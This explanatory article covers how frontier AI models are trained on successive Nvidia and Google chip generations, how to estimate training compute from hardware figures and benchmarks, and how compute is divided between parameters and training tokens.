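# Training frontier AI models on new generations of chips, and how their capabilities change during training

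## What happens in a frontier training run, and what has to be judged

A company might announce that its next AI model, still in training on new chips, already beats the model it sells today. How much outsiders can infer about the finished model depends on how far training has progressed and why the new model is ahead.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They are large neural networks that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI train on very large collections of text. Once trained, they write, program and carry out tasks for users. Training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands, according to the chip maker NVIDIA. Training lasts weeks or months, and the model changes throughout. Every few years a faster generation of chips arrives, and developers use it to train the next model with more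 computation.

Executives often talk about models in this unfinished state. *Meta AI chief says ‘Watermelon’ model has caught up to GPT-5.5* (Sunil, 2026) reports Alexandr Wang's claim about an upcoming Meta model. On 10 November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that xAI's unreleased Grok 4.8 had completed one stage of training and was in the next, with improving test results. He gave no scores, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. Researchers have documented training in detail mostly for small or open models. For the largest runs, the public evidence consists of a few system cards (the reports developers publish alongside a model), some outside tests, and remarks like these.

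### Parameters, tokens, loss and checkpoints

A language model is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Small research models have about a billion parameters, and frontier models have far more. Text enters the calculation as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. In each training step, software feeds in a batch of text and compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually followed. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times on a set of chips.

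Loss is the average error in these predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does the same for every other token in the test text, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A probability of 50% gives a value of 0.69, 10% gives 2.30, and 100% gives 0, so a lower loss means better predictions. Loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

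OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, unusually gives this figure for the company's own models, measured before any of the later training stages. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, is at about 0.99, GPT-4 is at about 0.91, and a recent model that began to produce new results in mathematics is at about 0.76. These figures correspond to a typical probability for the right token (a geometric average) of roughly 37%, 40% and 47%. These modest improvements accompanied very large changes in what the models could do, and according to the post, nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The figure cannot reach zero, because no text is perfectly predictable, but nobody knows how low it can go.

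OpenAI measured these losses on its own program code, and a different test text or a different way of cutting text into tokens would give different numbers. Comparisons between companies are therefore rare. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) describes one exception, in which Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, using OpenAI's tokens. That result puts MAI-2 Base close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

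During a run, the developer regularly saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints allow the run to resume after a hardware failure and let testers examine the model before training ends. A checkpoint from the middle of a run may perform worse than its amount of training would suggest, because it lacks the gains from learning-rate decay, when developers shrink the parameter updates towards the end of the run. For this reason, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied only finished models in *EvoLM*.

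### The stages of training

In OpenAI's simplified account, a developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model, and then applies other techniques to bring out what the model can do. In practice, training usually has four stages, and the boundaries between them can blur. Qi and colleagues put more than 100 models, none larger than 4 billion parameters, through a version of all four stages and measured the effects. These models were far smaller than frontier models, but the results show what each stage contributes.

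**Pretraining** is the first stage and usually the longest. The model learns to predict the next token across a huge, mostly unselected body of text, and picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any document. It may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions like it.

The **mid-training stage** keeps the same next-token method but switches to selected, higher-quality data, often with more mathematics and code and with longer texts. In the nearest equivalent in *EvoLM*, Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion more tokens, most of them mathematical. After brief training in answering questions, it solved 21% of a set of school mathematics problems. The same model without the extra 50 billion tokens solved 6%. Those tokens included 8 billion of ordinary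 web text, because models trained only on mathematics at this stage lost some general ability.

In **supervised fine-tuning**, the model trains on examples of questions with good answers. This mainly changes how the model behaves. It still predicts tokens, but it now responds to a request instead of continuing a document. A small amount of this training has a large effect. When the models in *EvoLM* trained repeatedly on the same 100,000 examples, they improved at the kind of mathematics in the examples until about the eighth pass, but their scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked after two to four passes and then declined. The quality of the examples also matters, and Musk said that xAI's engineers had spent considerable time cleaning theirs for Grok 4.8.

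In **reinforcement learning** (RL), the model attempts a task without an answer to copy, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the update shifts the parameters towards attempts that scored well. *EvoLM* scored each answer only as right or wrong. RL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 22.0% to 27.8% when it gave one answer per problem, and from 26.4% to 34.8% when the most common of its sixteen answers counted. When a smaller model was trained with RL for longer, its single-answer accuracy improved for eight to sixteen passes over the tasks, but the number of problems it solved at least once in sixteen tries fell after the fourth pass. Qi and colleagues concluded that RL had mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

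We can't safely extend that conclusion to frontier models. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that in mid-2023 his team saw the first results that convinced it that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in a chain of written steps before they answer. He describes this training as unlocking an ability of pretrained models, which is consistent with the kind of effect *EvoLM* found, but the effect appears larger. OpenAI calls the increase in capabilities drastic and says it does not show in the loss at all, so anyone who tracks only the loss will miss most of what happens after pretraining.

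The effect of the later stages also depends on the earlier ones. In *EvoLM*, models that had not been trained on the mathematical text sometimes performed worse after RL than after fine-tuning alone. So an observer can't predict the effect of the remaining RL on a model like Grok 4.8 by adding a fixed amount to its current performance.

### Training compute and the chips that supply it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) that go into a model. For pretraining there is a standard approximation:

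C = 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

One model in *EvoLM* had 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on 320 billion tokens, so its pretraining compute was 6 × 10⁹ × 3.2 × 10¹¹, or about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. A model with 4 billion parameters pretrained on 80 billion tokens would need the same compute, because it has four times the parameters but uses a quarter of the text.

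Many frontier models send each token through only some of their parameters, and N then counts only those. The formula fits RL poorly because the model has to generate its attempts before it can train on them, and generation also uses compute.

The length of the run is C divided by the useful speed of the chips, which is why chip generations matter. Nvidia announced Hopper, the generation of the H100 chip, in 2022 and its successor, Blackwell, in 2024. Blackwell came first in GB200 systems and then in the stronger GB300, or Blackwell Ultra, and Nvidia was reporting training benchmarks on both by November 2025. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the next generation, Rubin, was in full production, as RTÉ's *Nvidia CEO Huang says next generation of chips in full production* reported. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* forecast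 Rubin for the second half of the year, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* later gave the third quarter for first shipments and the fourth for larger volumes.

Despite the term "full production", Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) still described Rubin in late July as being in early bring-up, when engineers get the first systems working properly. Blackwell also took time to reach training. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on a mixture of Hopper and GB200 systems, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, about two years after Blackwell was announced, entirely on GB200. Rubin is therefore unlikely to have been used much to train models released in 2026, and "new chips" in a statement from that year most probably means Blackwell. Musk's figures for xAI's Colossus 2 site also suggest this. On 31 October he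 described two buildings with 220,000 GB300 chips each, set up for training, and a third due in late November, though according to Tesla Mag's *Un stand de tir et un entrepôt de Spam*, his posts are the only source.

Nvidia claims that most leading language models are trained on its chips, but some developers use others. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic uses both TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia's release dates therefore don't show when the whole industry gets new chips.

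### Why a newer model may be better

New chips are only one possible reason for a better model. The developer may have used more compute, or found methods that get more out of the same compute, such as cleaner data, an improved design or a new way of doing RL. The model may also have had more training since it was last tested. That training uses compute too, but it is part of the compute budget the developer had already planned for the run.

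*EvoLM* has fairly clean examples of how compute, methods and further training can each change a model's score. Doubling the pretraining text of a 4-billion-parameter model, and with it the pretraining compute, raised its mathematics score after fine-tuning from 11.3% to 22.0%. The same doubling raised the score of a model a quarter of that size only from 12.1% to 12.8%, so the gain from extra compute varies. *EvoLM* also varied how much ordinary web text was mixed into the 50 billion tokens of the mathematical stage. Scores ranged from 15% to 21% with the same compute, but they rose and fell irregularly as the share of web text grew, and some of that spread may be chance. Further training with reinforcement learning (RL) raised the smaller model's score from 12.8% to 17.5%.

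The three are much harder to separate at the frontier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of thirteen OpenAI models, the best public series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. At the faster rate, the drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take about six months.

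Models still made substantial progress during the slow years. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and its loss was barely better, so nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that period must have come from the stages after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. This strongly supports the second reason, better methods, although RL on this scale also uses compute.

The dates are only weak evidence that new chips caused the rapid fall in loss. The fall begins with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex entirely on GB200, but GPT-5.2 had already used some GB200 systems, and OpenAI has not said how much compute went into either model. OpenAI attributes the fall to long-term investment in research and compute, without saying how much each contributed, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that now help with the work. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training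 FLOP in place of dates, which would help considerably to settle the question. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve reflects an artefact of measurement; thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, given how little test text OpenAI held back.

If a model still in training already beats a finished predecessor, its lead will probably grow, because the older model has been through training stages that the new one has not yet reached. If the company has only compared two checkpoints of the same model, the improvement is what training normally produces and is weak evidence of the new chips' value.

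Someone who reads such an announcement therefore has to estimate how much training compute the new chips deliver, what the developer is using it for and for how long, and how far the loss will fall. They also have to predict which skills the lower loss will bring and how much RL will add, and to interpret test results from an unfinished checkpoint. If the model may be approaching a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires added safeguards, they also need to know whether safety tests are due before training ends. Finally, they have to judge how much of the company's statement outsiders can check.

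## Estimating how much training compute new chips deliver

Developers seldom publish the training compute of a frontier model, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware. They multiply four numbers:

C = n × P × u × t

Here n is the number of chips in the run, P is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, u is the utilization (the share of peak speed that the run turns into useful training arithmetic), and t is the length of the run in seconds. An observer can often learn n from an executive and P from a data sheet, but usually has to guess u and t.

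Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, is a good test of the method because Meta documented it unusually well. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. At the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the approximation C = 6ND. Utilization over the whole run was therefore about 35%. Meta measured 38% to 43% while the chips were training, and time lost to interruptions probably explains some of the difference.

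Utilization stays far below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, for results from other chips, and for groups of chips that handle earlier layers of the model. Engineers can recover some of this time with better software. In one test, NVIDIA gained 8% by sending data between chips while they were calculating, and another 4% by dividing the layers more evenly among groups of chips.

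### What a new generation changes

A new generation raises P, but it also changes the number formats the chip can use, its memory and its links to other chips. These affect utilization, so the peak speed alone is a poor guide to the gain. Nvidia's data sheets give roughly these figures for each chip:

| Chip | Peak in BF16 (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) | Peak in FP8 | Peak in FP4 | Memory | Chips in a fast-link group |
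|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | 1.0 | 2.0 | none | 80 GB | 8 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 190 GB | 72 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 280 GB | 72 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 290 GB | 72 |

Nvidia sometimes advertises speeds twice as high as these for BF16 and FP8. The higher figures assume that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros and that the chip skips them, a shortcut large training runs normally don't use.

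BF16, FP8 and FP4 are number formats that use 16, 8 and 4 bits per number. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and are quicker to move, and the chip can do more operations on them per second. According to NVIDIA, FP4 runs at twice the speed of FP8 on Blackwell and three times the speed on Blackwell Ultra.

Shorter numbers are also less precise. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values. NVFP4, Nvidia's version of FP4, partly makes up for this by storing a scale factor for every block of 16 numbers, so a block of very small numbers and a block of large ones can each use the full set of values. MXFP8, an 8-bit format, does the same with blocks of 32.

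Training makes many thousands of small corrections to a model's parameters. If rounding turns some of these corrections into zero or pushes them in one direction, the errors can build up until the loss stops falling or suddenly rises. Engineers therefore usually keep a more precise copy of the parameters and do the most sensitive calculations in formats with more bits, so a run that uses FP4 will do only part of its arithmetic at the FP4 speed.

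FP8 has a reasonable record in large runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for much of the training of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, in 2024. There is less evidence for FP4. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and reached nearly the same accuracy as with FP8. That was a long run but a small model by frontier standards, and Nvidia has an interest in the result. For the June 2026 round of a public benchmark, Nvidia moved a part of the calculation that is traditionally done in 16 bits to MXFP8, without harming the model's quality. But the test lasted minutes, and short tests can't settle the matter because instability may take weeks to appear.

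A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB of memory in BF16. That is more than one H100 has, so engineers have to split the model across chips, which then exchange intermediate results at every step. One Blackwell chip can hold the whole model. In a test that lightly fine-tunes a model of this size, NVIDIA found that eight Blackwell chips finished 2.5 times as fast as eight H100s (11.14 minutes against 27.93), and attributed part of the gain to avoiding those exchanges. Frontier models are too large for one chip of any generation, but more memory per chip lets engineers split them into fewer pieces.

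**Fast links.** Nvidia's fastest links connected eight chips in Hopper systems and connect 72, a full rack, in the GB200 and later systems. The number of chips linked this way matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, spread over many chips. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the chips send each token to the experts chosen for it and collect the results. They repeat this exchange when computing how to change the parameters. The next layer can't start until the results are back. As NVIDIA explains, small delays in each layer add up, and beyond a certain point adding chips no longer increases the speed. Inside a GB300 rack, each chip can exchange 1.8 terabytes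 per second with the others, counting both directions. The network between racks is about nine times slower per chip, so keeping the experts of one copy of the model within a rack avoids most of the waiting. Rubin doubles the speed inside the rack to 3.6 terabytes per second per chip.

RL benefits for a different reason. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must read the parameters in use from memory. The speed of the memory and of the links between chips therefore often limits RL more than arithmetic speed does. A large group of chips can hold the model and work on many attempts at once.

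In RL, the developer must also keep the chips that update the model from waiting for the chips that generate its outputs. In a test published in November 2026, Google ran both steps at the same time on 640 Ironwood chips, its seventh-generation TPUs, and the chips updating the model waited less than 3% of the time. That figure doesn't show how close either set of chips came to its peak speed. A utilization figure from pretraining is therefore a poor basis for estimating the compute in an RL stage.

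### Measured and advertised gains

The best public measurements come from MLPerf Training, a set of tests that the industry consortium MLCommons organises. Companies train the same model on their own systems, and the score is the time taken to reach a fixed level of quality. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, each company repeats a test several times, drops the fastest and slowest results and averages the rest. Results still vary by very roughly 5% in language tests, so the difference between a 1.4-fold and a 1.5-fold gain means little.

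The tests cover only a tiny part of a training run. In June 2025, MLCommons introduced a test that starts from the finished Llama 3.1 405B model and trains it on new text until the error reaches a target (MLCommons, 2025). MLCommons first tried starting from an early checkpoint, trained on 32 billion tokens, but the results varied too much between runs. The DeepSeek-V3 test also starts from a checkpoint and stops at a loss of 3.6 (MLCommons, 2026). In the Llama test, 512 GB200 chips did about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP at the highest speed NVIDIA reported. Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B took around 5,000 times as much compute.

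Within these limits, the tests allow direct comparisons between generations at equal numbers of chips:

| Change of chip | Test | Chips on each side | Minutes, old and new | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper to GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B, pretraining | 512 | 269.12 and 121.09 | 2.2 |
| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 1,024 | 8.03 and 4.14 | 1.9 |
| GB200 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3, pretraining | 256 | about 48 and 17.65 | 2.7 |
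| GB200 to Rubin | Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining | 72 | 13.70 and 7.16 | 1.9 |

The Hopper comparison is NVIDIA's and comes from the June 2025 round. The other three come from the November 2026 round, the first to include Rubin. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, calculated both GB200 comparisons from its own entries, and MLCommons has not verified CoreWeave's ratios.

The times for GB300 and Rubin on 1,024 chips come from Nvidia, as IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* reported, and they fit other entries in the same round. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA skaliert bis 10.240 GPUs und Google hält Schritt* also gives 4.14 minutes for Rubin. Google needed 31.96 minutes for the test on 256 GB300 chips. With perfect scaling, 1,024 chips would take 7.99 minutes, close to Nvidia's 8.03.

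Advertised gains tend to be higher than these. Nvidia's headline figure for Blackwell in June 2025 was "up to 2.6x", but that came from an image-generation test, and the gain in pretraining a large language model was 2.2. For Rubin, NVIDIA (2026) claimed in January that developers would need one-fourth as many chips to train a model. The largest gain in the table is 2.7, measured against GB200, the weaker of the two Blackwell systems. In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported smaller gains, with Rubin between 1.4 and 2 times as fast as GB300 across seven tests. The gain was highest for DeepSeek-V3 and among the lowest for RL. Better software may bring Rubin closer to the January claim, but for now it is safer to assume a gain of about two over GB300 in pretraining and less in RL.

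Peak speeds can overstate or understate how much faster a new chip trains models. Rubin's FP8 peak is 3.5 times that of GB300, well above any measured gain. GB300 has the same FP8 peak as GB200, yet it trained up to 1.6 times as fast at the same scale, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. GB300's larger memory or faster FP4 arithmetic could explain part of that speedup.

### Why the ratios don't multiply

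Multiplying the training speedups from Hopper to GB200 (2.2), GB200 to GB300 (1.6) and GB300 to Rubin (1.9) gives a speedup of nearly 7 per chip, but the 1.6 is the best case across several tests. An estimate of about 4.3 leaves out the gain from GB200 to GB300 entirely. CoreWeave's single comparison from GB200 to Rubin gives 2.7, lower than the 3.1 from multiplying the separate steps.

The models also differ, so a gain measured on one doesn't carry over to the other. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and depends much more on fast links. In CoreWeave's own tests, Rubin's advantage over GB200 was a factor of 2.7 on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.9 on the small Llama model.

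Software is the larger problem, because each result depends on both the chip and the software available at the time. According to Hardwareluxx, software improved the results of unchanged Nvidia hardware by 20% to 85%, depending on the test, between the June and November rounds of 2026. In the Llama test, 512 GB200 chips took 121 minutes in June 2025, and NVIDIA reported that 5,120 Blackwell chips took 10 minutes in November 2025. The second run was 12 times as fast with ten times the chips. Adding chips can't normally produce more than a proportional gain, so the rest must have come from other changes, such as better software and the FP4 arithmetic that Nvidia introduced in that round. The Hopper result of June 2025 had none of these later improvements, so a chain of ratios would wrongly count all of their gains as gains from the new chips.

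The same caution applies to a record that Nvidia published in 2026. Nvidia pretrained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300 chips and reached 1,648 TFLOP per second per chip, compared with 606 in earlier results on GB200. It described this as a roughly threefold gain in one generation. The ratio is about 2.7, and Nvidia also wrote that software alone had made the same GB300 system 1.5 times as fast in six months. With a different software package, JAX, the same number of GB300 chips reached 1,025 TFLOP per second per chip on the same model.

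The vendor reported the record itself, using a few hundred chips and engineers who specialize in tuning software, so the figure is most useful as an upper bound for estimates. It equals 66% of the chip's BF16 peak or 33% of its FP8 peak, so a utilization figure means little without the number format.

A hundred thousand chips also train a model more slowly, per chip, than a few hundred do. Engineers can split each batch of text among more chips, but then each chip does less work between exchanges of data. They can instead use larger batches, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from each additional token. In the DeepSeek-V3 test of June 2026, CoreWeave needed 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GB300 chips and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many chips were therefore only 2.7 times as fast, though CoreWeave describes this as near-linear in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion*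 (2026). Rubin lost less than 3% when Nvidia went from 256 to 1,024 chips, but those are much smaller clusters.

These tests probably exaggerate the efficiency losses in a real run, because they are short and spread a small amount of work over many chips. Still, no public test comes near 100,000 chips. The largest in November 2026 used 10,240 GB300 chips and took 1.38 minutes.

The method also works for other companies' chips, using those chips' peak speeds. In November 2026, 8,192 of Google's Ironwood TPUs completed the DeepSeek-V3 test in 1.70 minutes, compared with 1.53 minutes for the same number of GB300 chips. A developer that trains on the latest TPUs therefore need not be far behind one with as many Blackwell chips.

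### The size of GPT-6 Astra's run

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is the best recent case for trying the method. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the newsletter Stratechery that it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the usual name for Nvidia's AI chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports this along with a post by Nvidia's chief executive, who gave a similar number and named Grace Blackwell systems with 72 linked chips. The article's text treats his number as a count of 72-chip racks, which would mean 7.2 million chips and contradicts both Brockman's remark and the article's own headline. Such posts are easy to misread this way, and the mistake would make the estimate 72 times too high.

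Grace Blackwell covers both GB200 and GB300, and the two have the same BF16 peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. OpenAI has not published the utilization or the length of the run. Llama 3.1 suggests 35% for utilization. A length of 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, is only an assumption. The estimate is then:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This assumes that each chip does 8.75 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about half of Nvidia's record on GB300. For a much larger run, which has to cope with failures and slower links between racks, that seems reasonable. Other plausible choices change the answer considerably:

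| Format and peak (FLOP per second) | Utilization | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 25% | 60 | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| BF16, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 35% | 60 | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| BF16, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 35% | 90 | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |
| FP8, 5 × 10¹⁵ | 20% | 90 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| FP8, 5 × 10¹⁵ | 35% | 90 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| FP8, 5 × 10¹⁵ | 35% | 120 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of nearly six. The two highest are hard to believe if Astra is a mixture-of-experts model, since they require 1.75 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second from each chip, more than Nvidia's record on 256 chips. A common mistake is to replace the BF16 peak with the FP8 peak but keep the same utilization, which doubles the result. FP8 rarely doubles the actual speed, because communication between chips speeds up less than arithmetic. Utilization is therefore usually lower with FP8, and the row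 with FP8 at 20% is quite close to the main estimate. A sensible range is about 3 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The upper end corresponds to 100,000 chips running at Nvidia's record speed for 90 days.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind notable models, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. On the main estimate, Astra's run therefore used more than 30 times as much compute as GPT-4's but only about 1.4 times as much as Grok 4's. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 includes a large amount of RL, and Brockman didn't specify which stages of training his 100,000 chips covered. There is strong evidence that Astra used far more compute than GPT-4, but it doesn't establish that Astra used more than Grok 4.

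### Failures, new racks and shared clusters

All these figures assume that the chips run throughout training. In practice, hardware fails, and in a conventional training run one failed chip can stop all the others, because every step needs results from all of them. Engineers then replace or bypass the faulty part, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

Meta's report on Llama 3 contains the best-known public record of such failures, though it describes older hardware. During 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips, the run had 466 interruptions, of which 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The chips still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so each unexpected interruption took up less than about 19 minutes on average.

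The same failure rate per chip would stop a run on 100,000 chips about every 30 minutes. If each stop still cost 19 minutes, the developer would lose more than 60% of its time. A cost of five minutes would reduce the loss to about 16%. A developer that trains on this scale must either recover much faster than Meta did, have more reliable chips, or let most of the run continue while a few chips drop out. The time lost is

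lost share ≈ (restart time + half the interval between checkpoints) ÷ average time between failures

An observer should subtract this share unless the utilization figure already accounts for it, as the 35% derived from Llama's total chip-hours does. Nvidia's record does not account for it because the record measures speed while the system is running.

Racks with 72 linked chips add another difficulty, because one fault can make the whole group unusable for a job. NVIDIA advises developers not to assign every chip in a rack to a single job. In its largest Llama test in June 2025, it used 64 of the 72 chips in each of 39 racks, or 2,496 in total. A developer that does the same trains on 11% fewer chips than it has installed.

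New racks are also less reliable at first. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks because of problems with reliability and immature software. OpenAI has since trained both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra on Blackwell chips, so developers can evidently keep such systems running for long enough. Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia has published a log like Meta's that would show how much time was lost to failures.

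Rubin is now at a stage that Blackwell has already passed. Nvidia's largest Rubin entry in November 2026 used 1,024 chips, a tenth as many as its largest GB300 entry. CoreWeave ran its Rubin tests on clusters that it says customers use to train frontier models, but the longest result it announced took less than 18 minutes. Even if the test results hold up, estimates for the first large Rubin runs should assume lower utilization than on Blackwell and allow for a late start.

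A site can also hold many more chips than any one training run uses. Developers use the same chips to serve customers, test new methods and generate text for RL, and some, such as xAI, train several models in parallel. If a run uses 40% of a site's chips, an estimate based on the total will be 2.5 times too high. The number of chips may also change during a run as new buildings open, in which case the observer has to estimate the compute for each period separately and add the results.

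Brockman's figure for Astra is fairly useful because he linked it to a specific run. Huang's statement that 400,000 more chips are coming is much weaker evidence, because PC Gamer presents it as a plan to bring hardware online for whatever OpenAI builds next. If all 400,000 chips trained one model for 90 days, at the same BF16 speed and utilization as in the main estimate, they would deliver about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If OpenAI gave a quarter of them to the next model, its run would be no larger than Astra's unless it lasted longer or used the chips better.

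## Deciding what to spend the compute on and how long to train

A developer whose new chips train twice as fast can finish the same run in half the time, or do twice as much training in the same time. It can use the extra compute for a larger model, more text or more RL. It can also give the chips to its researchers for experiments, which improve the next model only if they lead to better methods. Two companies with the same chips can therefore produce very different models.

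### Dividing pretraining compute between parameters and text

In pretraining, the approximation C = 6ND forces a choice. With the compute fixed, a developer that doubles the number of parameters has to halve the number of tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best division by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. One of their methods was to fit a formula to the final loss L:

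L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when 1% more parameters would reduce it as much as 1% more tokens would. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this follows if α and β are nearly equal, in which case the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter.

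To test the idea, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training the older Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of a set of exam-style questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Other models of the time were also far from the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-3's ratio as about 1.7 tokens per parameter.

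With D = 20N, the compute is 120N², so

N = √(C/120)

For the 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra, this gives about 2.4 trillion parameters and 48 trillion tokens. The result applies to a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Both numbers grow with the square root of compute, so doubling the compute raises each by only 41%.

The rule has held up fairly well, but this budget is about 1,200 times Chinchilla's. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the formula Hoffmann and colleagues had published implied about 70 tokens per parameter, not 20, because their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula gives about 20 at Chinchilla's size and about 15 at 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Data from other models can give quite different answers. In *Skaling* (2026), a formula of the same type gives about 380 tokens per parameter at 2 × 10²⁵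 FLOP, while a new formula and more direct estimates give 20 to 40. All of these estimates extrapolate to ten times the compute in the data. At 380 tokens per parameter, the Astra-sized budget would train a model of only 550 billion parameters on 210 trillion tokens.

### Why developers depart from this split

The compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't include the compute needed to run the model after training. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about 2. Use has therefore taken as much compute as pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For the model with 2.4 trillion parameters, that is about 145 trillion tokens.

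A smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. By the corrected formula, a model with half the parameters would need about 2.8 times as many tokens, or 136 trillion, and 40% more training compute. It would use half as much compute per token when run, and these savings would offset the extra training compute after about 120 trillion tokens of use, which popular products might reach quickly.

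Developers often deliberately overtrain models, meaning they train them on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) cites Llama-2-7B, with about 290 tokens per parameter, and Gemma 2-9B, with about 890. (The paper mislabels these ratios as multiples of the recommended ratio.) It argues that overtraining helps even more when a model makes many attempts at each problem, because each attempt by a small model takes little compute. The same should apply to RL, which also depends on many attempts. Large models have stayed closer to the compute-optimal ratio. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had about 39 tokens per parameter. Heavy overtraining may also make later stages of training less effective.

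The best ratio of training tokens to active parameters is less certain for mixture-of-experts models. In a discussion of *How to update if pre training is dead* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter estimated that a model using one in 32 of its parameters for each token needs about 240 tokens per active parameter, about six times as many as a dense model. With 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that would mean about 700 billion active parameters and 170 trillion tokens. The estimate is rough, but it illustrates how little an outsider can infer about a model's size from its compute.

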